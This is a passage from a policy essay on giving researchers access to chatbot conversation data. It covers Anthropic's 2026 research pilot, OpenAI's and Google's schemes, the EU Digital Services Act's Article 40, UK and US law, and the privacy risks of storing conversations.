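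The researchers could not test their questions on Claude users' conversations, so they practised on WildChat, which they could read. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared their labels with Claude's. The labels agreed 56% of the time at first, and the researchers rewrote the definitions until agreement reached 100%. This is weak evidence that the questions would work elsewhere, because the researchers measured the improvement on the same conversations they had used to fix the wording.

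They next ran the questions on 10,000 WildChat conversations to see whether the answers were spread across the categories. They measured this with normalised entropy, *H*/log *K*, where *H* is the Shannon entropy of the answers and *K* is the number of categories. The result is 0 if every conversation gets the same label and 1 if the labels are spread evenly. The question about stakes scored 0.75. So Claude was using more than one category, but it could still have been choosing the wrong ones, since labels assigned at random would score close to 1.

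Anthropic then ran the final version on 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from 25 April to 9 May 2026. For each one, Claude considered whether the task could be undone, who would see the result and how much damage an error could do, and chose a level. Helen's question about telling her practice would probably count as consequential. Stanford would receive a total that counted her conversation but did not identify it.

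Of the conversations with a task to rate, 20% were ephemeral, 24% operational, 44% consequential and 12% high-stakes. The headline finding is that 56% were consequential or higher, but 34% of all the conversations had no task to rate, so the share of the whole sample is about 37%. Anthropic reports that "over half of Claude conversations" involved consequential tasks, but does not mention there that the figure excludes conversations with no task to rate.

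Researchers can combine the answers to several questions. Shao and colleagues found that about 24% of conversations seeking legal or financial guidance were high-stakes, and that high-stakes conversations averaged 12.4 turns, compared with 6.5 for ephemeral ones. But they could not open a high-stakes conversation to see whether the extra turns involved careful checking or correcting Claude's mistakes.

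### The 2026 pilot

Stanford was one of three partners in Anthropic's pilot. The others were the Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. Each group had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations. Stanford and Oxford studied Claude.ai, the ordinary chatbot, and METR studied Claude Code, a tool for programmers.

Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) describes the terms on which the company worked with outside researchers. It chose groups with expertise it lacked, but it also already knew these groups and trusted them to cope with an unfinished system. It paid for the runs and helped the researchers phrase their questions. Its lawyers and privacy staff reviewed the final questions.

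All the conversations came from the Free, Pro and Max plans. Anthropic left out Team and Enterprise customers, as well as developers who use the API to build Claude into their own products, so the studies miss much of the work people do through an employer's account. For Claude Code, Anthropic sampled only users who had agreed to let it train models on their data. It mentions no such condition for Claude.ai.

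The contracts let Anthropic review the work on four grounds: user privacy, information that could help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and research accuracy. The researchers could otherwise publish whatever they found, including results the company disliked. They had about 60 days to analyse the data and share a first draft. Anthropic asked for some corrections to the drafts and says these were about how the method was described.

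Before handing over the results, Anthropic removed or redacted some of the clusters from open questions:

| Partner | Share of clusters | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Stanford | 1.9% | 4.28% |
| Oxford | 3.33% | 3.85% |
| METR | 1.8% | 2.96% |

Anthropic says it shared most clusters about misuse and withheld only those that described how users got around its safeguards. Shao and colleagues instead write that Anthropic removed fewer than 5% of conversations, which "did not comply with their usage policies". A reader of their Stanford paper could conclude that the data contain no misuse. The two accounts need to be reconciled before anyone uses the results to estimate how common misuse is.

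The Oxford figures also leave out one question. Anthropic removed all of its results because it strongly suspected that the question's poor wording had produced misleading clusters. Anthropic may well have been right, but Oxford could not check this against the conversations.

The Stanford study is the most complete of the three. In 72% of conversations the user led and Claude assisted, while in 18% Claude did most or all of the work. Among common tasks, making slides was the most automated. About half the conversations had friction, such as a vague request or a wrong answer, and users tried to fix the problem in 79% of those.

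The most useful result for safety is how people used Claude's answers. Users took an answer unchanged less often when the stakes were high (13%) than for ephemeral tasks (21%). But they also reworked answers less often in high-stakes conversations (52%) than in consequential ones (60%), and more often asked Claude only to explain. Shao and colleagues worry that this could weaken human oversight where it matters most. However, the evidence covers only what happened in the chat, so a user who copied a draft contract and corrected it elsewhere would be counted the same as one who signed it unchanged.

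The Stanford paper's second headline figure is that Claude taught the user something in 67% of conversations, but this leaves out the roughly 30% in which the user wasn't trying to learn. Claude taught the user something in 117,544 conversations, or 47% of the whole sample.

Oxford and METR had only early results when Anthropic announced the pilot. Oxford found that people were more positive when Claude was warm and pushed back more when Claude refused or disagreed. It is unclear which caused which, since a hostile user may provoke the refusal. Anthropic also warns in an appendix that *Clio* tested the method's accuracy on topics but did not validate it for users' emotions or the model's behaviour. Most of what Oxford studied falls outside those tests.

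METR compared the time people took on coding tasks with Claude's guesses of how long the tasks would have taken without AI. Newer models appeared to save more time. METR checked the guesses against known times from an earlier study of developers and found that the two were correlated. But the guesses could be correlated with the real times and still be consistently too long. If they were always double the real time, for example, every estimate of time saved would be too high, though comparisons between old and new models would be less affected.

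Anthropic's economists were working on a similar subject. The company's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. This overlap is one of the pilot's better features, because a company's conclusions about its own product can now be compared with an outsider's.

Anthropic has published the exact results that the three groups received, after privacy researchers at Imperial College London tried and failed to identify anyone in them. According to *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations*, an article on the site of the compliance vendor Captain Compliance, the release has 2,077 rows and is about 5.6 megabytes. Readers can use it to recalculate Stanford's percentages, but not to relabel a conversation.

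### Why some questions misled

Anthropic's own researchers rewrite their questions many times over several weeks. The outside groups could not do this with Claude data because each new set of results would have needed another privacy review. WildChat was a poor substitute because its conversations are more casual and creative than Claude's. Some questions that worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories when Anthropic ran them on Claude conversations.

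In its guidance for the partners, Anthropic warns that Claude will answer any question it has to answer, even when the conversation contains no evidence. If asked about users' attitudes to running, for example, Claude might infer from a request for book recommendations that someone prefers sitting down and therefore dislikes running. Similarly, a researcher who asks what Claude did wrong in each conversation will get a fault for every one.

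Claude's instructions for describing clusters add to the problem by slightly favouring clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This is sensible for a safety team that would rather investigate a false alarm than miss something, but in a research study it can lead Claude to label ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice" and simple agreement "uncritical sycophancy".

Cluster sizes are unreliable too. Two runs on the same conversations produce different clusters, and each conversation is assigned to only one cluster, although roughly 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. Anthropic therefore advises against using the clusters to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends multiple-choice questions instead, with an option for "nothing notable".

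The advice is sound, but it makes wording the choices the hard part. As Nicholas argued, regulators need to know how often things go wrong. A multiple-choice question can produce that number, but someone still has to verify that Claude classified real users' conversations correctly.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI and Google also publish findings from their users' conversations, but they give outsiders different things.

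| Scheme | Who sets the questions | What outsiders receive |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pilot | Three invited groups | Counts and cluster descriptions, now public |
| OpenAI Economic Research Exchange | Selected researchers, with OpenAI's priorities in view | Approved usage data under a confidentiality agreement |
| OpenAI Signals | OpenAI | Public tables of aggregate figures |
| Google's ATLAS | Google | A report on the findings |

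Signals is the easiest to use. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) breaks down messages from July 2024 to September 2026 by topic, country, age group and other features. Anyone may reuse the figures if they give credit, under the licence in *Download data and methodology* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI publishes figures only for large enough groups and adds random noise, a form of differential privacy that limits how much any one person's data can change a result.

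A journalist can use Signals to see whether people are asking ChatGPT for more technical help than last year, but not how ChatGPT replies to people in distress, because OpenAI has not published a table on that. OpenAI also leaves out users who have opted out of training and those who have declared an age under 18 (Adam Raine was sixteen). Protecting children's data is a good reason to exclude minors, but doing so makes Signals useless for studying harm to most teenagers who gave their real age.

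In June, OpenAI (2026) launched the Economic Research Exchange, which lets researchers ask new questions. The company's request for proposals offers a $25,000 grant, $7,500 a month for an assistant, and access to "privacy-safe" data on how people use its products. Selected researchers or their assistants do the analysis, whereas Anthropic's staff ran the analysis for its partners. OpenAI asks applicants how detailed their data must be and whether they want to link it to outside records, so some projects may get finer data than Signals provides. Researchers cannot read the conversations, since OpenAI (2026) says it will not share conversation data "under any circumstances".

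According to OpenAI, the first cohort has 14 projects, with researchers from institutions including the University of Chicago, Berkeley, HEC Paris and Vrije Universiteit Brussel. The suggested subjects are economic: jobs, firms, education, household welfare and public services. OpenAI says the list is not exhaustive, but it judges proposals partly by their relevance to its economics team's priorities. A psychologist who wanted to study delusions or self-harm would have difficulty meeting that criterion.

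OpenAI also has more room to influence publication than Anthropic gave itself. Researchers keep control of design and analysis, but they must share intermediate findings and publish through an agreed review process. One purpose of the review is to ensure "appropriate context", which is a broader test than checking for privacy breaches because almost any unwelcome result could be said to lack context. The public terms do not specify who decides if OpenAI and the researchers disagree.

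ATLAS has the largest sample and gives outsiders the least access. Google's software first removes personal details and replaces the identifiers that could link a record to its logs. Google's Gemini model then summarises each conversation, and the system discards the full text. The system groups the summaries, drops any group with fewer than ten users and matches the rest to official lists of occupations and household activities. Only a small team of researchers can use the final data. The economists Diane Coyle and David Autor advised on and reviewed the report. Iscenko and Strand (2026) say in *Understanding the AI economy* that Google's wider research programme works with academics.

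The report found that 86% of conversations were unrelated to work. Google designed the process for economics, and its filters remove health information before the analysis begins, so a researcher studying medical advice might find the symptom or diagnosis missing. The study also omits business products such as Google Workspace. Axios reports in *Google* (2026) that the company keeps no logs for them, so opening ATLAS to everyone would not fill this gap.

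### What still depends on the company

A company that chooses the researchers can influence the findings without censoring anyone, by picking people who ask convenient questions. Nothing suggests that Anthropic did this, and METR worked on a difficult subject, whether AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic says a first trial needed partners who could tolerate delays and faults, and it now invites any researcher to express interest. Its contracts also protect unwelcome findings, but that doesn't help critics who never get a contract. Publishing the rejected proposals, with reasons, would let others judge whether the company was avoiding difficult subjects.

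Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that competition also discourages companies from releasing usage data, even when the public would benefit, because rivals could learn about a company's customers. Anthropic's right to review for confidential information is reasonable, but outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the company was using it to protect a trade secret or to avoid embarrassment.

A more serious problem is that researchers can't read the conversations, and Anthropic largely concedes this. The company says errors are hard to catch because nobody can compare the categories with the conversations. So far it has offered researchers written guidance and practice on WildChat, but these didn't prevent the misleading questions. It is looking for better ways for researchers to develop their questions.

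Anthropic could partly remedy this by having staff read a sample of conversations for each outside question, as they did when they tested Clio, and publishing how often Claude's label was right. An independent auditor could do the same on the company's premises. Either way, only one or two people would read a few hundred conversations. Oxford would have learned whether its lost question was really faulty, and Stanford's 56% would have a margin of error based on Claude users.

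The pilot also treated each conversation separately, so researchers could not have used it to see how Claude's replies to Helen changed over nine conversations. Anthropic drew a new random sample for every study and says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows people over time. Donated histories can show such changes. A company could also study them by applying researchers' questions to each account's full history, but a summary of someone's conversations over a year reveals more about them than a summary of one chat.

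None of the companies has promised to continue. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive and has not decided whether it can expand it. The computing is cheap. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81. The expense comes from the legal, privacy and manual reviews, which also make the results safe to release. OpenAI's published terms create no obligation until both sides sign an agreement. Google intends ATLAS to be a series but had not decided how often to update it when Axios reported on the launch.

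Figures already published will remain available if these schemes close. But a researcher tracking whether chatbots are getting better at handling suicidal users has to ask the same question every year, and any company can currently decline to answer after the first year.

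## A legal right of access for vetted researchers

Supporters of the third position want to give vetted researchers a legal right to a company's data, so that the company can no longer choose to stop answering them. The European Union already has such a law for the largest online services, and in August 2026 it brought ChatGPT under that law.

### Why ask for compulsion

Researchers who study social media have already lost some of the access that companies gave voluntarily. In 2023, Twitter, now X, withdrew its free research API, a channel through which programs request data. Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, the following year (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). TikTok still has a research API, but Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, call it "mysteriously incomplete and buggy". A company can therefore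 withhold data without formally refusing anyone access.

Researchers who lose access to a social media platform's API can still collect public posts, at some legal risk. Chatbot researchers can't do this, except with the few conversations that users share by link.

A legal right of access would also change who chooses the researchers. Anthropic picked its three partners, and OpenAI judges proposals partly by its own economists' priorities. With such a right, all researchers would apply to the same regulator, including a company's strongest critics.

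A legal duty to share data doesn't guarantee good data. The EU also gives researchers a right to publicly visible data on large platforms, but in the first year they met inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data, according to the Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre. The European Commission can, however, punish companies that don't comply. It fined X €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers public data, as the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran notes in *The DSA Two Years On* (2026). The investigation took two years, longer than most researchers on grants can wait.

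### How Article 40 works

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online services, puts extra duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 40 covers access to their data. Paragraph 12 gives a right to publicly visible data, while paragraph 4, the part that matters for chatbots, lets vetted researchers request data that the public cannot see. The European Commission set out the detailed procedure in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), which supplements the act. Applications opened on 28 October 2025.

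Imagine a psychologist at a Dutch university who wants to know whether ChatGPT's replies to teenagers who mention self-harm change over weeks of use. Under the article, whose text the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces in *Art. 40 DSA*, and the delegated act, her request would go through these steps:

1. She applies for this one project. She must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose her funding. She must show that she can protect the data, that she needs these data for this length of time, and that the research concerns "systemic risks" in the EU or the company's measures against them. She must also promise to publish her results free of charge.
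2. She can send the application to the Dutch regulator, which gives an opinion. The decision belongs to the regulator in the country where the company has its EU base. For OpenAI this is Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán, which normally has 80 working days.
3. If the Irish regulator approves, it sends OpenAI a "reasoned request" that sets out the data, the dates and the means of access.
4. OpenAI has 15 days to ask for changes, on one of two grounds. Either it does not have access to the data, or handing them over would seriously weaken the security of its service or the protection of confidential information such as trade secrets. It must suggest another way to meet the request. The regulator then has 15 days to decide.
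5. If OpenAI still disagrees, it can ask for mediation and pay for it. The regulator may decline, and its decision stands if mediation fails. OpenAI can also go to court.

If every stage took the maximum time allowed, the psychologist would wait nearly eight months. The regulator may also extend the first stage if it gives reasons.

The regulator, rather than the company, also decides how she gets access. The company might send her a copy to keep in secure storage. For more sensitive data, the regulator can require a secure processing environment. Its operator must give each researcher an individual login, guard against unauthorised copying, log access and provide enough computing power for the project. The operator can be a third party or the company itself. A third party would be better for a study critical of the company, because the company would otherwise hold a log of what its critics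 had looked at.

Other rules in the delegated act address problems that voluntary schemes have had. The company must supply the codebooks and change logs that researchers need to understand the data. It cannot restrict standard analytical tools or demand early deletion unless the regulator's request includes those terms. It must publish a catalogue of its data, but researchers may also ask for data not listed there. The company gets no right to review the findings before publication, which both Anthropic and OpenAI reserve in their own schemes.

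### The first applications

By 19 May 2026, regulators had received 49 applications, most of them for social media data and some about AI features, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). That is few for the whole EU, and early results were poor. In Germany, researchers withdrew six of the eight applications made by the end of 2025, as PPC Land reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026).

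Goanta and Iamnitchi applied on the first day for TikTok data on paid political content around Romania's 2024 presidential election, including TikTok's internal moderation guidelines and posts that users had reported. They had published on Article 40, and two members of the team had taken part in a pilot of the procedure. The Irish regulator rejected the application in February 2026 because it failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that its members were university researchers, because their documents were not in an official language of the Irish authority.

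They blame themselves more than the regulator. They had written something like a grant application, but Article 40 is a legal procedure, and a company may later challenge the decision in court. They now advise applicants to involve the university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the start. This is sensible for a large university, but a small research group may have none of these people.

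It is unclear whether anyone has received data yet. After the Irish regulator issued guidance in February 2026, the law firm Matheson wrote in *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act* that the regulator had not used its power to request data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries take visitors away from news sites. AlgorithmWatch's own account, from the week the rules took effect, mentions only a request.

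### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, a category that previously held only Google Search and Bing. It was the first AI chatbot in the law's strictest tier, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). OpenAI had declared about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, more than three times the threshold. OpenAI has four months to comply, so its new duties begin around the end of December 2026. Nobody has yet been able to use the right of access to get data from it.

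ChatGPT fits the search engine category awkwardly. The law defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and ChatGPT often answers without searching anything. The Commission calls it a "hybrid service". Bruns (2026), in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act*, notes from a conference talk that the law has no category for very large AI services. Lawyers had disputed whether a service that writes its own answers could count as a search engine. The designation settles that for now, but it is less clear how much of ChatGPT it covers.

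### Does the right reach private conversations?

One argument for a narrow answer is that the user figure counts only people who use ChatGPT's search function. Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that these people are only part of ChatGPT's EU audience. The Commission has also designated just one function of other services. It designated Snapchat's social network but not its messaging, and it designated WhatsApp only for Channels, its feature for public broadcasts. On this reading, researchers could request data on how ChatGPT chooses and cites websites, but not a long conversation about a user's divorce.

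The comparison with messaging apps is weaker than it looks. Snapchat and WhatsApp fall into the law's other category, platforms, which covers services that spread users' content to the public, so it is natural to leave out private messages. Search engines don't spread users' content in this way. Google searches are private too, and Article 40(4) exists to give researchers access to non-public data.

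Vermeulen and Lemoine offer two arguments for a broader answer. First, the designation decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. Second, OpenAI must also assess risks from its service and "related systems", and the chat function may be one of those. The delegated act supports this argument a little. Its examples of data that researchers may request include what individual users saw and how they engaged with it, and these examples may change, but the act does not mention chatbot conversations.

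Even the narrow reading would cover some private conversations, because a user can confide in ChatGPT and set off a web search in the same message. It might not cover many, though. In Amani and colleagues' test, GPT-5.3-chat searched the web for 14% of opening messages. That figure is a rough guide, since ChatGPT may behave differently in the app and may search later in a conversation. Still, a right limited to searches would probably miss much of what the Dutch psychologist needs, because ChatGPT has little reason to look anything up when a teenager describes a bad night.

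No Commission statement since August appears to settle the matter. The announcement said that the Commission could investigate the functions behind ChatGPT and any related system, but that concerns the Commission's own powers rather than what a researcher may request. The EU's data protection authorities could have clarified the matter in the EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026), adopted on 17 September, but the guidelines have no section on Article 40. The first answer will probably come when the Irish regulator rules on a request for conversations and OpenAI objects.

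The meaning of "data" is also open to dispute, because neither the law nor the delegated act defines it. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) argues that platforms use this gap to offer only aggregated, anonymised datasets that they have defined in advance. OpenAI could argue that tables like those in Signals are enough for most projects. The regulator would then have to decide whether the researcher has proved, as the law requires, that she needs the text of the conversations.

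### What counts as a systemic risk

Systemic risks include illegal content and harm to minors, physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security. Many everyday questions about chatbot safety fit under these headings. A researcher could ask whether replies worsen users' distress, whether medical advice is dangerous, or how often ChatGPT gives voters the wrong polling place. A study of how much time programmers save by using AI, like METR's work with Anthropic, would have difficulty qualifying.

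Article 40 is harder to use for exploratory research, such as the search for unnamed harms that the Center for Humane Technology wants, because applicants have to explain in advance which data they need and which risk the data concern. They could perhaps call the project a study of mental well-being, but a request for a large random sample of conversations would look disproportionate to a cautious regulator.

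The right also covers only designated services. A companion chatbot with two million lonely users would fall outside it, however much harm it did, because designation depends on size.

### The companies' objections

*Researcher access under the Online Safety Act* sets out the industry's worries. It appeared on Project DisCo, a site run by the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade body for technology companies. The article is about Britain's plans, but most of its objections apply equally to Article 40.

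Its main objection concerns user privacy. Even if a company replaces names with codes, it cannot know whether a researcher has other datasets that could identify the users. The article also warns that hostile states could try to get through the vetting. EU law addresses these risks through checks on the researcher and the setting. Applicants must assess the risks and describe their safeguards. The regulator can consult data protection authorities, insist on a secure environment and end access for anyone who no longer meets the conditions. Companies cannot refuse simply by citing data protection law, because the delegated act treats an approved request as a legal obligation, which gives them a lawful basis for sharing personal data, including health data.

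These safeguards are serious, but they don't fully answer the objection. The data need not pass the European test for anonymous data, and researchers can rely on legal grounds other than the users' consent. Someone who told ChatGPT about a miscarriage might not be reassured that the stranger reading about it had an individual login. Reading such a conversation is more intrusive than counting likes on public posts, and the drafters were thinking mainly of social media.

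Project DisCo wants companies to be able to reject requests on trade-secret grounds. Article 40 lets them object, but an objection leads to a different form of access, not automatically to a refusal. The regulator considers how likely and how severe the harm is, and whether the conditions of access already prevent it. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations are not an automatic reason to refuse. This is a sensible compromise, since almost anything a company knows about its users has some commercial value.

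The same test applies to security objections. These could be stronger for chatbots than for social media, because conversations in which users defeat a chatbot's safeguards show others how to do it. Under Article 40, OpenAI could ask to withhold such conversations, as Anthropic did in its pilot, but it would have to convince a regulator and offer an alternative, such as access only in a secure environment.

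Project DisCo also objects to the cost. It warns that companies could receive large numbers of tailor-made requests, with 15 days to respond to each. Expense is not one of the two grounds on which companies can object to a request, but so far there have been only 49 applications across the EU in almost seven months. The article suggests starting with defined, aggregated datasets. This would protect users better, but it would have the same main weakness as the companies' own schemes.

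### Britain's unused power

In Britain, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) added a section to the Online Safety Act 2023 that lets ministers make rules requiring regulated services to give information to independent researchers of online safety. The rules could include fines and inspections and create a new body to run the system, but they cannot require anything that breaks data protection law. The government had not made the rules by 30 March 2026, when a minister told Parliament that it had not yet published a consultation on them, according to Parallel Parliament's *Internet* (2026).

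*Researchers' access to information from regulated services* (2025), a report by the communications regulator Ofcom, sets out three options. The government could clarify what the law already allows, such as data donation. It could make companies give researchers access directly, with a regulator to enforce the duty. Or it could appoint an independent intermediary to vet researchers and manage access. In one version, the intermediary would hold the data itself. This is close to the trusted store that campaigners want, except that companies would have to supply the data. Ofcom says intermediaries could build trust and make sensitive data available to researchers, but it warns of high costs and doubts whether any existing body has the skills.

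In September 2026 a taskforce of researchers funded by Smart Data Research UK, a public research programme, favoured a statutory intermediary, built in stages. Boutopoulou, the report's lead author, treats the intermediary as a complement to web scraping and data donation. Combining them is a good hedge because donation can continue while ministers write the rules.

The taskforce was concerned with social media, and a British right of access might not cover all chatbots. In February 2026 the government was planning tighter oversight of AI chatbots that fell outside the existing safety rules, according to PYMNTS's *UK Considers Australian-Style Social Media Ban for Under-16s* (2026). Ministers can demand research data only from services that the Online Safety Act regulates, so whether any new access rules cover those chatbots depends on how the government extends oversight to them.

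### Reports instead of access in the United States

American chatbot laws mostly require companies to follow safety procedures and report on them. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, covers companion chatbots. From July 2027 their operators must tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year how many times they referred users to crisis services, and describe how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. The office will publish the figures. An earlier draft also required outside audits, but legislators dropped that requirement. New York's companion law requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human.

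Neither law gives researchers access to conversations. A count of referrals alone is also a poor measure of safety. A chatbot could refer more users because it detects distress better or causes more of it, and nobody could tell which without seeing what came before the referral.

In Congress, the GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would require age checks and keep companion chatbots away from minors, but it too lacks a right of access for researchers. The bill closest to Article 40 is the Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators from both parties have reintroduced. In its 2023 version, the National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, would have reviewed researchers' proposals. That version applied to services used mainly to view other users' content, such as Instagram. The bill would not cover an ordinary chatbot such as ChatGPT unless its sponsors widen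 that definition.

Another proposal is for AI developers to share detailed usage data with statistical agencies such as the Census Bureau. These agencies already hold confidential records about households and firms, and their staff face criminal penalties for disclosing them. They could also combine figures from several developers and compare them with official records of jobs and wages, which no AI company can do alone. This would greatly improve research on AI and work, but it would do much less for research on harm. A statistical agency would want to know how many nurses use a chatbot and for which tasks, but would have little reason to collect what the chatbot told them.

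## The case against building a central store

Donated collections, company-run analysis and a legal right of access all depend on somebody keeping the conversations. People who hold the fourth position think it is safest to keep no record at all, and they would rather nobody built another store. A second copy could also be stolen or demanded by a court, and its holder may later find new uses for it.

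The objections that privacy critics usually raise about AI companies apply at least as well to a central store, which exists so that more people can study users' conversations. Psychiatric Times' *Chatbot Privacy Is an Oxymoron* (2025), an opinion article, warns that people tell chatbots things they would never tell another person and lose control of them once the text leaves the system. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, adds that chatbots with memory can store personal facts in a form that is hard to delete. Users seem to know how much they reveal. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, by Tran, Lu and colleagues, surveyed 300 American ChatGPT users, and 82% rated chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive, a higher rating than they gave email.

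### Court demands

The best-documented danger is that parties to a lawsuit can ask for stored conversations, even when the case has nothing to do with the users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 over the use of its articles to build AI systems, and other news organisations and book authors brought similar cases. The plaintiffs asked for ChatGPT conversations to find out how often it reproduced their work.

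In May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all the chat records it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days. According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, along with most developers who used the API. Chats that users deleted still disappeared from their view, but OpenAI kept a copy in a separate system for its lawyers. The order did not affect businesses with a "zero data retention" agreement, because OpenAI had never stored their text. This supports the critics' main point, since a court can only order a company to preserve conversations that have been recorded.

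The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025) ended OpenAI's general duty to keep new chats on 26 September 2025. (Almost three months later, Psychiatric Times reported that the duty still applied.) OpenAI still had to keep the records it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to preserve new chats from accounts linked to dozens of named websites, most of them news sites.

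The plaintiffs also wanted to read a sample. They first proposed 1.4 billion conversations, then asked for 120 million and finally agreed to 20 million. OpenAI expected to search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations, while the plaintiffs wanted all of them. In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to de-identify the whole sample and produce it. She later extended the order to the authors.

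OpenAI (2025) objected that removing names, contact details and identifying numbers would still leave what people had written about their finances or immigration status. It also cited the plaintiffs' estimate that 0.001% to 0.006% of ChatGPT conversations related to their work, which would be 200 to 1,200 conversations in a sample of 20 million. OpenAI offered to find those with search terms and to use automatic classifiers to describe the rest.

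OpenAI had an obvious interest in giving its opponents less evidence. Wang also found that the other conversations were relevant to OpenAI's defence, because they showed what else people use ChatGPT for. But OpenAI was right about the limits of de-identification, which would leave Helen Marsh's tremor in the text. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* describes the same process as intended to mask "other private information" as well as identifying details, which is hard to reconcile with what the company told the court.

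District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He relied on three safeguards: the reduced size of the sample, the de-identification and the court's limits on who could see the records (National Law Review, 2026). He also noted that users had given their conversations to OpenAI voluntarily. OpenAI says it has complied, using access controls designed to stop the Times from copying or printing irrelevant chats.

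In March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million conversations. *OpenAI must produce millions more ChatGPT conversations in US copyright cases* (Whitford and Rubenfeld, 2026) describes them as recently discovered. They date from before OpenAI added a filter to stop ChatGPT repeating protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the news outlets accused OpenAI of hiding and destroying evidence and asked the court to punish it (O'Brien and Noveck, *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false" (World IP Review, *NYT accuses OpenAI of lying and destroying evidence*). At the start of November the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the training was lawful (Rijo, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York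 Times*, 2026).

An independent store that received a legal demand for its records might defend its donors less well than OpenAI defended its users, because a small charity could not afford the months of argument that OpenAI could. Stein's point about voluntary disclosure might also count against people who had deliberately donated their chats. A store would be a less natural target for such demands, though. The Times demanded OpenAI's records because it was suing OpenAI, and American courts are supposed to protect outsiders to a case from unduly burdensome demands.

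Users also depend on the holder's willingness to fight legal demands for their records. When music publishers sued Anthropic, the company offered to produce a sample of five million records, according to OpenAI. The Times then used that offer as an argument against OpenAI.

### Police and government requests

In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant asking OpenAI for information about the person who wrote particular prompts. Homeland Security investigators were trying to identify the administrator of child-abuse websites. The suspect had told an undercover agent about using ChatGPT and shared some of the prompts.

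Few people would object to that investigation, but the method is more worrying, because the police started with a piece of text and asked who wrote it. The same method would work equally well against someone who had asked about getting an abortion where it is illegal. According to Psychiatric Times, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has said that the company must hand over private conversations if subpoenaed, although he thinks they deserve the kind of privacy people have with a therapist.

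A store could receive the same request. If it kept donors' payment details or contact addresses, it could name the donor. If it kept no link between donors and files, it could identify the donor only when the text itself showed who wrote it.

### Leaks

Most leaks so far have come from simple mistakes by companies that few users would expect to hold their secrets. According to Tran and colleagues, WotNot, which supplies chatbots to businesses, exposed over 340,000 chat files in 2024 through an unprotected cloud system.

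A much larger leak came to light in early 2026. Chat & Ask AI, an app that passes users' messages to models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, had misconfigured its database, and an independent researcher got in. Malwarebytes' *AI chat app leak exposes 300 million messages* (2026) reports the researcher's claim to have reached 300 million messages from more than 25 million people. 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations* found that the exposed chats included requests for painless ways to die and for help with suicide notes. Safety researchers particularly need to understand conversations like these, which are also among the last that users would want a stranger to read.

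In October investigators found that 302.ai, another third-party AI service, had left 17.6 million files exposed. Over 144,000 of them were chat logs containing personal information, although nobody confirmed that anyone malicious had opened them (Tech Times UK, *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files*, 2026). In November Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, disclosed its second security incident. This one exposed some conversations with the AI assistant in the note-taking program Notion (Ofonagoro, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, 2026), many of whose users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

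These cases show that each extra organisation that handles the records needs competent security staff. A store would have to pay for them every year, including after its first grant ran out. The cases don't show how likely a research store is to leak, because nobody has counted all the holders that kept their records safe, and a store could keep its files off the public internet, which a chat app cannot easily do.

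### New uses

A holder can also do harm without losing any data. Its managers may change, or it may run short of money and realise that the conversations are valuable. In September 2025 Anthropic began asking Claude users to choose whether it could train models on their chats. Psychiatric Times objects that the company had previously used chats only if people opted in. Anthropic now keeps the data of those who agree for five years instead of 30 days. Charities pose this risk too. Crisis Text Line, an American helpline, gave data from its conversations to a company it had helped to create.

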